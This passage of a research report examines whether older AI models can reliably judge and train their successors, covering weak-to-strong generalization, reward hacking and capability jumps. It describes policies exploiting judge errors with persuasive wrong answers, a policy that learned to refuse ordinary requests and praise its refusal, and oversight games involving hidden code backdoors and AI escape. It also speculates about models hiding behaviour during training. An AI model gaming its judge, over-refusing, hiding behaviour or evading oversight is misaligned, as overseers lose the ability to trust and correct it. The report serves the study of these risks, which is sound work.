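| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Teacher | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The teachers were smaller than their students but started out better at the tasks, because they had already trained on correct labels. They were weak only compared with how well the students could eventually perform. An old model judging a new one may be in a worse position, since the new model could be better at the task before it gets any feedback.

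To measure how far two models make the same mistakes, Goel and colleagues compare their observed agreement $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ with the agreement $c_{\mathrm{exp}}$ they would expect from two unrelated models of the same accuracy:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}}-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

Two unrelated models that each get 80% of two-choice questions right should agree on $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ of them. If they agree on 84% instead, $\kappa$ is $(0.84-0.68)/(1-0.68)=0.5$. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give to each option.

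Students gained more when they were less similar to their teachers. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student.

The researchers also looked at questions that the teacher got right but the student got wrong even after training on correct labels. Students trained on the teacher's labels answered 42.2% of these correctly. The researchers interpret this as knowledge passed on by the teacher, though some of it could be luck, since each question had only two possible answers. On questions that the teacher got wrong but students trained on correct labels got right, students trained on the teacher's labels scored 71.9%, so their existing knowledge evidently mattered a great deal.

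Similarity causes another problem when the weaker model is a judge. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark, without an answer key, 39 models' answers to difficult questions. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation remained after controlling for the evaluated model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, answering 51% correctly compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

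These findings are correlations, since the researchers could not make two models less similar without changing their abilities, but they are a reason to be cautious about using a model's predecessor as its judge. The two probably share training data and methods, so the judge may have little to teach the model and may accept mistakes they both make. A judge from another developer might do better, but perhaps not by much, because among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes even when they came from different developers.

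### Weak labels for preference training

In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) went beyond classification and used a weak model's labels to train models that write answers. The labeller was OPT-125M, a Meta model with 125 million parameters. They first trained it on human preferences from part of Anthropic's dataset of conversations, then used it to choose the better reply in the remaining pairs. The students had between 1.3 and 13 billion parameters, so the largest was about 100 times the size of the labeller. They trained each student to imitate the preferred replies, then trained it on the pairs using DPO.

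The table gives results for the smallest student. A separate reward model with 7 billion parameters scored the student's replies. Before any of this training, the student's score was about 2.2.

| Labels | Agreement with people | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | 100% | 4.63 |
| OPT-125M | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| Human preferences with random errors | 60.6% | 3.91 |

The small model's labels worked about as well as human ones. Their slight lead in the table isn't significant, because the averages over five random splits of the data were 4.81 and 4.67, and individual runs varied by more than that difference. The larger students gave similar results. When GPT-4 compared replies from five pairs of students, it preferred each side about half the time.

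In the last row, random errors did more harm than a weak model's own errors, which seems to contradict what Burns and colleagues found. This is probably because OPT-125M's labels differed from people's mostly on pairs of similar quality. Where the labels differed, the reward model scored OPT-125M's choice higher 44.3% of the time. Random errors also reverse pairs in which one reply is much better, and so teach the student to prefer a bad reply. The harm depends on how much worse the wrongly preferred reply is, as well as on whether the errors form a pattern.

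Tao and Li's results also look much better than the 10% PGR that Burns and colleagues found for predicting human preferences, but the two studies measured different things. Burns and colleagues counted how often the student predicted people's choices, while Tao and Li scored the replies it wrote. A student can write good replies without predicting every choice between replies of similar quality. Tao and Li argue that human preferences are too noisy for prediction accuracy to be a good test.

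OPT-125M had been trained on human labels for exactly this task. GPT-4, given only a prompt, was a somewhat worse labeller for the same 1.3-billion-parameter student. The result therefore supports using small judges trained on human labels, much as Raychev and colleagues' results supported using small judges that had learned from a larger model. It is weak evidence about how well an old general-purpose model would judge its successor. The pairs of replies were also fixed in advance, so the students could not try new replies on the labeller and learn which ones it would wrongly prefer.

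### Fixed labels and active search

A weak judge's random errors needn't do lasting harm in reinforcement learning either. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer with probability $t$ and every wrong one with probability $f$, regardless of what the answer looks like. Then the expected reward is $t$ for a right answer and $f$ for a wrong one. The errors make training slower, but as long as $t$ is larger than $f$, the policy can raise its average reward only by giving more right answers.

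Problems arise when the judge accepts some kinds of wrong answer more often than right ones. In an invented example, 60% of the policy's answers are right, and the judge accepts 90% of them. Another 39.9% are ordinary wrong answers, and the judge accepts 20% of them. The remaining 0.1% are wrong answers that contain a trick, such as a fake review, and the judge accepts 98% of them.

The trick hardly matters when the labels are fixed, because only about ten of 10,000 answers from the untrained policy would contain it. A student that learned to label answers from the judge's verdicts might also accept the trick, but that would affect only those few answers.

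Reinforcement learning can make the trick common. With the acceptance rate as the reward $r$, the earlier formula for the best policy, which multiplies initial probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, gives:

| | Right | Ordinary wrong | Wrong with trick | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0.62 |
| Strong restraint, $\beta=0.1$ | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.90 |
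| Weak restraint, $\beta=0.01$ | 17% | 0% | 83% | 0.97 |

When the restraint is strong, the large difference between 90% and 20% has the most effect, and the policy becomes very accurate. When it is weak, the small difference between 98% and 90% matters more than how rare the trick was at the start. A policy that gradually moves away from its starting point would therefore improve and then get worse, as Kenton and colleagues' policy did.

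The contrast is strongest when the labels cover ordinary answers, the teacher's systematic errors are rare among them, and reinforcement learning runs long enough for the model to find those errors.

A strong model can learn systematic errors from labels alone if the errors are common and easy to recognise. A judge that often prefers the longer of two replies will teach that preference to a student without any search. When Burns and colleagues put all the wrong labels on the longest prompts, students learned the errors very quickly. Even with ordinary teachers, some students began to learn the errors before finishing one pass through the data.

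Fixed labels also don't guarantee that the trained policy will stay close to the answers in the data. The over-optimisation curves that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fit DPO. If the judge labels the policy's latest answers after each round, the difference between DPO and reinforcement learning nearly disappears, because the policy can then build on answers the judge wrongly preferred in the previous round.

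Reinforcement learning is safer when it can't search far, either because the policy never produces the trick or because the developer stops training early or strongly restrains the policy. But the developer can't tell from the average reward how much restraint is enough, since the average reward is highest in the row with the worst policy.

A stronger student may also be an advantage with fixed labels but a risk in reinforcement learning. In the experiments with fixed labels, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes. But a larger policy that understands a judge's mistakes well enough to ignore them may also be able to exploit them, and reinforcement learning rewards it for doing so.

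Weak-to-strong generalization could still help RLAIF at an earlier stage, if a developer fine-tuned a copy of the new model on the old model's labels and then used that copy as the judge. Burns and colleagues studied reward models with something like this in mind, and the PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences suggests that the copy could become much more accurate than the old model. But the copy would be very similar to the policy, and so likely to miss the same mistakes. Training a policy against it would still tend to find its errors, even if it made fewer than the old model. Wen and colleagues didn't test this either, since their agents' tasks were all classification.

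## How could a sudden jump in capability break AI feedback?

In the DeepMind experiment, the policy started roughly level with its judge and never got far ahead of it. The gap could be much wider if a developer has already chosen its current model to judge the next one, and the next one turns out to improve by much more than the usual step between generations (a capability jump). Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and policy had similar architectures and training data, and that a much wider gap might lead to different kinds of failure.

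None of the training experiments so far started with an old general-purpose judge that was already far behind the policy it was training. Predicting what a jump would do therefore means combining separate findings with some guesswork.

### Answers unlike any the judge has seen

Before training, a developer can test the judge only on answers that existing models have written. A much more capable model might solve problems by methods that no earlier model could use, so the judge's test results might not apply to that model's answers.

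Unfamiliar answers don't always cause trouble. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge calibrated on answers from four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B. Calibration adjusts the judge's stated probabilities so that, for example, answers it rates 70% likely to be right are right about 70% of the time. The researchers then froze the judge and used it to train a different model, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3.

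Across 25,600 of the policy's answers per run, the judge's probabilities were off by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with about 14 for a more ordinary way of reading a score from the same underlying model. The judge's average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, so the run showed no sign of reward hacking.

This policy was small, though, and probably no more capable than the best of the four models used for calibration. Its answers were new to the judge but not especially advanced. It is still unknown whether a judge stays reliable when answers are unfamiliar because they are better.

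### Mistakes that are harder to catch

There is much better evidence that a stronger model's mistakes are harder to catch. When Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's answers, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Qwen3 is the generation after Qwen2.5, so the second comparison is close to an old model judging its successor.

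Zhou and colleagues limited the comparison to problems that every model got wrong at least once, so the stronger models' mistakes didn't come from a harder set of problems. Mistakes shared by two models from the same developer may explain part of the difference, but not all of it, because nearly all the judges showed the same pattern.

When weak models made mistakes, they often contradicted themselves, which gave the judge an easy reason to reject the answer. When strong models made mistakes, they were more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, producing a tidy solution with a wrong result.

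Training depends on the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers. Suppose Qwen2.5-72B accepted 95% of right answers from both models. The difference would be $0.95-0.32=0.63$ for the Llama model's answers and $0.95-0.83=0.12$ for the Qwen3 model's. A jump in capability of that size would remove about four-fifths of the useful signal before the policy had learned to exploit the evaluator.

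Zhou and colleagues used these verdicts to filter answers, not to train models. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. When they kept only the answers GPT-4o accepted, the difference shrank to 2.5 points. GPT-4o helped the weaker model more because it could catch more of that model's mistakes.

### Right answers that the judge rejects

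A judge might also reject a correct answer because it can't follow the reasoning. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists human raters' ability to recognise good performance as one of the strong assumptions behind RLHF. RLAIF makes the same assumption about the AI judge.

Zhou and colleagues found that judges accepted more right answers as the writers became more capable, with the rate approaching 100% for the strongest writers. But judges accepted fewer right answers as the problems got harder. They tended to work out their own solution and compare it with the writer's, and on hard problems, 39.1% of wrongful rejections involved a mistake in the judge's solution. A jump in capability could make such rejections more common, since a developer would probably give a more capable model harder problems.

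The effect on training is conjecture, but the arithmetic is simple. Imagine that a policy can use an old method that gives the right answer 50% of the time or a new one that gives it 90% of the time. The judge accepts 80% of right answers reached by the old method but only 40% of those reached by the new one, along with 20% of wrong answers from either. The average rewards are

$$0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2=0.50,\qquad 0.9\times0.4+0.1\times0.2=0.38$$

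Training would favour the old method, and the policy would lose some of the ability that made it better than its predecessor, even if it wrote nothing misleading.

### Finding the judge's errors sooner

The evidence is mixed on whether a more capable policy exploits the same judge sooner. In the creative-writing study, larger policies peaked earlier with the reasoning judge, but policy size made little difference in Gao and colleagues' experiment and had no consistent effect in Wang's.

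The clearest examples of a sudden change come from older experiments with simulated traffic, epidemics, blood glucose control and an Atari game. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) designed nine flawed reward formulas for these settings. They trained policies of different sizes on each formula, then measured how well each policy achieved the intended goal. In five of the nine cases, larger policies did worse at the intended goal, and in four of those five the drop was abrupt.

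In one traffic simulation, the policy controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The true goal was a short average journey, but the reward formula favoured a high average speed. Small policies learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Policies above a certain size learned to stop their cars on the slip road. Average speed rose because most cars were already on the motorway, but the average journey took much longer because the stopped cars never got through.

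This resembles an old judge evaluating a new model, because the reward stayed the same while the policies became more capable. Pan and colleagues found little warning before the abrupt drops, so a developer couldn't have predicted them from the trend among smaller policies. But these policies weren't language models, and the reward came from a fixed formula instead of a judge. Greater ability did no harm in four of the nine cases. In one of them, larger policies flew the plane in the Atari game more skilfully and scored better by the true measure too.

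Sudden changes can also occur within a training run. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes earlier experiments in which the true reward and the imperfect reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed. In Liu and colleagues' runs with reasoning judges, the gold evaluator's scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. The researchers think the policies had found effective strategies after enough exploration. At least one policy learned to refuse ordinary requests and praise its own refusal. A more capable policy might find such a trick in fewer steps, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

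### How smooth progress can cause a sudden failure

Failure can be abrupt even if the policy improves smoothly and the judge never changes. In an invented example, a policy can either make an honest attempt at a problem or write a persuasive answer that is always wrong. Honest attempts are right 60% of the time. The judge accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of ordinary wrong ones, so an honest attempt earns

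$$0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.2=0.56$$

on average. If the judge accepts the persuasive style 50% of the time, that style earns less than honesty, so training makes it rarer. If the judge accepts it 60% of the time, it earns more, and training makes it more common.

Suppose that 5% of answers use the persuasive style at first, which gives an accuracy of 57%. For simplicity, assume that training can change only how often the policy uses each style. The table applies the earlier formula for the best policy, with $\beta=0.01$, to models whose persuasive answers are increasingly convincing.

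| Persuasive answers accepted | Share of answers in that style after training | True accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01% | 60% | 0.56 |
| 54% | 0.7% | 60% | 0.56 |
| 56% | 5% | 57% | 0.56 |
| 58% | 28% | 43% | 0.57 |
| 60% | 74% | 15% | 0.59 |
| 62% | 96% | 3% | 0.62 |

Between the first row and the last, the persuasive style becomes only 12 percentage points more convincing, but accuracy after training falls from 60% to 3%. The average reward rises slightly, so monitoring it would not reveal the drop in accuracy.

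If each generation were only slightly more persuasive than the one before, the developer would first get a model like those in the middle of the table, and might notice the problem while accuracy was still 43%. With a sudden jump, the developer could go straight from a model like the first row's to one like the last row's.

But a jump should also make the policy better at solving problems, which raises the reward for honesty. If $q$ is the share of honest attempts that are right, and the judge accepts right answers at rate $t$ and ordinary wrong ones at rate $f$, the persuasive style pays only when its acceptance rate $a$ satisfies

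$$a>f+q\,(t-f)$$

If honest attempts are right 90% of the time, their average reward is 0.74, and persuasion no longer earns more even with a 62% acceptance rate. If they are right 30% of the time, their average reward is only 0.38. A jump is therefore dangerous if the policy gets better at persuading the judge faster than it gets better at solving the problems. The danger is greatest on problems that remain hard for the new model.

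### Oversight as a contest between unequal players

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes as the capability gap between two models grows. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an adversary that tries to get past it. Each model has one Elo rating as overseer and another as adversary. As in the creative-writing study, the difference in ratings gives the chance of winning, so an overseer rated 400 points below the adversary should win about 9% of games.

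The researchers also rated each model's general ability using its score from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They propose that skill at a particular game stays flat until a model has enough general ability to play at all. Skill then rises in a straight line as general ability increases, and flattens out again once the model plays as well as the game allows. For example, extra intelligence doesn't help someone who already plays noughts and crosses perfectly. Results from a simple counting game broadly fitted this pattern.

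Because of the two plateaus, a jump has different effects on different tasks. If the policy can already fool the judge as well as anyone could, further improvement adds no danger. If the judge is on the lower plateau, it is useless even before the jump. A jump does the most harm when it moves the policy up the slope between them and the judge does not improve.

Engels and colleagues tested language models in four games:

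- **Mafia:** villagers try to identify the one player secretly working against them.
- **Debate:** two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and the overseer decides which is right.
- **Backdoor Code:** the adversary hides a flaw in a program for the overseer to detect.
- **Wargames:** in a simulated story, an AI tries to escape from a company and another model tries to stop it.

Debate gave the most encouraging result. Models with more general ability were better at judging debates but no better at winning them. The pattern was similar on three of the four question sets, while on the fourth neither judging nor debating clearly improved with general ability. Each set had only 20 questions.

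In Backdoor Code, adversaries benefited much more from general ability than overseers did, mainly because more capable models wrote more backdoors that worked. Working backdoors from more capable models were no more likely to escape detection. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' mistakes in maths, factual questions and reasoning are harder to catch, so a jump in capability could affect the detection of those mistakes more than the detection of planted flaws.

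Engels and colleagues estimate that, with a gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is close to chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The models in the study differed by at most 274 points, from Llama 3.2 3B to ChatGPT-4o, so all four estimates extend the fitted lines beyond the data.

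The models played these games from prompts, without any training against the overseer, so the results show how well an overseer does before optimisation starts.

### One large step or many small ones

A developer could try to avoid a wide gap by using a chain of models in which each oversees the next, similar to the chain Burns and colleagues used for labelling. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight, and calculate its chance of success by assuming that every step must succeed.

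Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage when the two models have equal general ability, because the game favours it. It must eventually oversee a model with 800 points more general ability. If skill in both roles rises one point for each point of general ability, and the steps are equal and independent, the chance of success with $n$ steps is

$$P(n)=\left(1+10^{(800/n-400)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

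| Steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 300 | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps help at first because the overseer is in a stronger position at each one. Beyond about four steps, the extra chances to fail outweigh this benefit, so slow progress would not make the chain safe.

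A sudden jump could make a well-planned chain less likely to succeed. Suppose the developer expects four steps of 200 points, but the second new model is 600 points ahead of the first. The first step succeeds 76% of the time and the second only 24%, so the chance that both succeed is 18%, compared with 33% for all four planned steps.

The overseer's initial advantage matters more than the number of steps. Doubling that advantage to 800 points would raise the four-step chain's success rate from 33% to 88%. With no advantage, a chain would do slightly worse than a single step, and neither would succeed more than about 1% of the time.

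Independence is a strong assumption, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge. If the same few conditions decided whether every step succeeded, the eight steps would tend to succeed or fail together, and the chain's success rate could be as high as 85%. If a successful step could still leave a small error that weakened the next overseer, the rate could be below 27%.

The model also allows only two outcomes for oversight, success or failure. In RLAIF, a policy can lose a few points of accuracy and still be useful. The DeepMind policy, for example, was still useful some way past its peak. The percentages are best read as an illustration of the trade-off, not as a forecast for a training programme.

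### Errors passed from judge to successor

An optimistic argument for using each generation of models to train the next resembles mathematical induction. If one generation is sound, it can train a successor that is only slightly more capable and that is less capable than its judge for much of its training. That successor can then train its own successor in the same way. A sudden jump weakens both assumptions about the successor. The new model is much more capable than its judge, and it may have overtaken the judge while learning to predict text, before receiving any feedback.

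The chain could also pass on errors. If a judge rewards a certain kind of wrong answer, its successor learns to write such answers, and may accept them when its turn comes to judge. Whether this makes errors build up depends on how many survive each generation. In a simple invented model, the error rate $e$ in generation $k+1$ is

$$e_{k+1}=\rho\,e_k+s$$

where $\rho$ is the fraction of the judge's errors that its successor keeps and $s$ is the rate of new ones. If $s$ is 2 percentage points and $\rho$ is 0.5, errors level off at 4%. If $\rho$ is 1, they increase by 2 points every generation. If $\rho$ is greater than 1, training amplifies them, and they grow faster each time.

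The experiments with fixed labels suggest that $\rho$ can be well below 1, since larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes. Reinforcement learning could raise $\rho$ by reinforcing mistakes that the judge accepts. The self-rewarding experiments come closest to a test over several generations. Most models kept improving, but one got worse in its third round. These experiments measured overall answer quality and didn't trace particular mistakes from one round to the next.

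Wang's experiment suggests which errors might survive a change of judge. Llama-3.2-3B, which hadn't been used in those training runs, scored wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled the Llama model. Answers that had fooled the two larger judges raised its false positive rate by up to about a third of the possible increase, though part of this came from right answers that the automatic check had misread. A new judge may catch its predecessor's crudest errors but miss the ones that fool many models.

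A jump could either weaken or strengthen inheritance. The new model may understand enough to recognise its predecessor's mistakes, but it may also have learned new ones that the predecessor was too weak to notice. More speculatively, a judge with its own goals could reward answers that serve them, or a policy that knows it is in training could hide behaviour the judge would penalise.

### Improving the judge as well

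A jump harms AI feedback only if the judge falls behind the model. If a new training method produced the jump, the developer might be able to use the same method on the judge. Engels and colleagues' results suggest this would help in some tasks. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers gained more from general ability than adversaries did, so an equal improvement on both sides would favour the overseer, though in Backdoor Code it would favour the adversary.

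The developer could also give the old judge more computation, for example by letting it reason longer before each verdict. The DeepMind experiment indirectly supports this, since removing the judge's private reasoning led to faster reward hacking.

Pandit and colleagues give another reason to think the judge needn't be as capable as the policy. They had three leading models check their own solutions to competition problems, and each model checked a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is an easy test to pass, because a judge that accepted every step would score the same on both measures. Still, the models must have caught some of their own errors, which suggests that a somewhat weaker judge could also be useful.

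After a large jump in capability, giving the judge more computation may not be enough to keep its feedback reliable. Zhou and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped judges, but even judges that reasoned at length had more trouble detecting stronger models' errors. Filtering the strongest models' maths answers raised accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points, whether the judge was GPT-4o or the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B.

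## Do new generations of models arrive in jumps?

Whether a new model counts as a jump depends on the measure used and the earlier models it is compared with. It might gain unusually many points on an index that combines many tests, or go from failing at one task to doing it well while its general score rises as usual. It might also be far ahead of its own developer's previous model, even though rivals have already released models that fall between the two. For AI feedback, the gap between one developer's successive models matters most, because the previous model is the likely judge of the new one.

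### The general index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. On this scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch's data from September 2026 include 13 reasoning models that set a record on release. (A reasoning model has learned to work through a problem at length before answering.) Of the 12 steps between them, 11 added between 0.3 and 3.2 points. The other, from OpenAI's o1-mini to its o1 in December 2024, added 6.0. The arrival of reasoning models three months earlier was also a large step, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on the same day. They scored 5.8 and 6.6 points above the previous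 record holder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Progress also sped up. Epoch AI's trend line for the best models without reasoning rises by 6 points a year, and its line for reasoning models rises by 14. When the first reasoning models came out, their line was about 4.7 points above the other, or roughly nine months of progress at the old rate. This looks like a modest jump followed by faster growth, although some gap is likely whenever lines are fitted separately to two groups of models. Another Epoch AI analysis dates the acceleration to April 2024, before any of these reasoning models existed.

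The newest large step is hard to interpret. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November. The previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 164, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch's September trend line, extended to November, predicts about 168, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174, so the new score is at the upper limit of that interval.

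Part of that ten-point difference may come from the index itself. Days before the release, Epoch moved it to a new statistical model, which Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says gives better estimates of uncertainty. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on how the method treats perfect scores. This could happen because a perfect score implies unlimited ability if benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it. The analyst then has to replace the perfect score with something like 99% or 99.9%. That choice can shift the ability estimated from a single test by several points, though results from other tests would dilute the effect.

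### Successive models from one developer

The record score can rise in small steps even if each company's models improve in large jumps, because different companies take turns setting the record. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch's index changed hands 17 times after February 2024, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks.

The table compares models from the same developer, using Epoch's September scores and release dates. The last column shows how much the record would have risen over the same period at 14 points a year.

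| Older model → newer model | Days apart | Gain in points | Gain at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 → Opus 4.1 | 75 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 77 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → Opus 4.6 | 73 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 25 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) → o1-preview | 37 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick → Muse Spark | 367 | 19.5 | 14.1 |

Each score is uncertain by a few points in either direction, so the first two gains could be close to zero. The other four gains are too large for this uncertainty to explain.

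The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3. Most of the difference between the two came from reinforcement learning that taught R1 to reason, so a large step in capability doesn't require a larger model.

Most of Meta's 19.5-point gain from Llama 4 Maverick to Muse Spark is a year of normal progress that appeared in a single release. Meta went a year without releasing a model that appears in Epoch's table, and the record rose by about 14 points in that time. If Meta had kept Llama 4 Maverick as its judge, the gap between it and Muse Spark would have been just as wide as if the whole field had jumped at once.

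Release dates may exaggerate these steps, because developers have unreleased models that could serve as judges. Outsiders can't use the public index to measure how large a step Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, was from the model before it, because Epoch's September table doesn't list it. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes, Anthropic tracked its own progress with a private version of the index that relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

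Version numbers don't reliably show the size of a jump in capability either. GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5. Epoch AI found dramatic gains on the leading benchmarks of the day both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But OpenAI released several other models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it never had to rely on GPT-4 to judge GPT-5.

### Steps on a single task

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.50% (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026) and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026). The score rose sixtyfold between models released less than six months apart. On Epoch's index of general capability, Opus 5 was 6.6 points ahead of Opus 4.6, almost exactly the gain expected at 14 points a year. A developer could not have predicted the jump on the games from that index.

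Later results show that the software around a model can also produce a jump in scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation confirmed that figure with OpenAI's tools for managing the model's context, but measured 62.7% with its standard set-up the same day. A judge without such tools could fall behind a policy that has them, even if both are copies of the same model.

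Large changes on one test are less mysterious given how scores relate to general ability. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

where $C$ is the model's position on the index, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ is the steepness of the curve. Two models listed by Epoch AI give a rough idea of $a$ for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. A model at 138.8 points solved 8% of them, and one at 142.0 solved 19%, which implies $a\approx0.31$. On that curve, equal steps of six points would take the score from 8% to about 37%, then 79%, then 96%. The middle step looks like a breakthrough and the last looks like stagnation.

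A single release can also bring a large step on one task and a smaller one on another. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1, while the score on a programming test rose from 56.3% to 69.9%. Fable 5.1 might therefore remain a reasonable judge of its successor's code but not of its robot control. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) says that Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions, found 14.4% more software vulnerabilities than Mythos 5.1 on one internal test, but was roughly on par with the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's other tests of that skill.

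Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that software can mark, and these tasks least need an AI judge. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that progress on real work is much slower than on benchmarks. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of research task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular forecasts implied. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee on Epoch's own work tasks, although two of them led Epoch's index.

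Hong's test covers a single point in time, so it can't show how large the step is from one generation of models to the next. Company data also depend on which tasks staff choose to hand over. Still, steps may be smaller on open-ended work than benchmarks suggest. Smaller steps would help a judge that lags behind the model it trains, though open-ended work is also harder to judge.

### Emergent abilities

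The debate over sudden abilities began with older and much smaller models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they collected dozens of examples. In one, GPT-3 models with fewer than about 13 billion parameters scored near zero on short arithmetic problems, and accuracy rose sharply at about that size. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the rise.

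Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring caused much of the effect. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules. One gave credit only for an answer that exactly matched the correct one, and the other only if the model rated the correct option above all the others. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic answers that were nearly right, GPT-3's scores improved smoothly with model size. They also used a strict scoring rule to make image models seem to gain abilities suddenly.

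In an invented example, a problem takes ten steps, a model has the same probability of getting each step right, and one mistake makes the final answer wrong.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average steps right | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

The middle column rises steadily, while the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply. Anyone who tracked the middle column would have expected the improvement.

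If per-step accuracy improves gradually, a jump in the share of problems solved is easier to forecast, but it still affects a developer who needs a judge. Suppose the policy gets 95% of steps right and the judge gets 80%. On a problem with ten independent steps that must all be right, the policy will succeed about 60% of the time. A judge that has to solve the problem itself to check the answer will succeed about 11% of the time.

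Later work suggests that scoring doesn't fully explain the jumps. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks models performed no better than chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring rules. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that training models on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. They used this to predict, in some cases, whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

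The blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to track progress and set the pace of development. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If Du and colleagues are right, a smooth decline in perplexity could still take a model past the threshold for a particular task.

### The sharp left turn and the case for continuity

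Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known argument that a jump would defeat earlier safety training. In *A Central AI Alignment Problem* (2022), he predicts a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI system's abilities start to carry over to many fields at once but the good behaviour its developers trained into it does not.

His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving children, and the intelligence it produced also worked for physics and engineering. The drive to reproduce didn't carry over in the same way, and people invented contraception. Soares argues that bad reasoning gets corrected in every field because plans based on false beliefs fail, but that nothing corrects a goal that has drifted from what the designer wanted. If that is right, a judge's approval of a model's behaviour before such a change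 is weak evidence about its behaviour afterwards.

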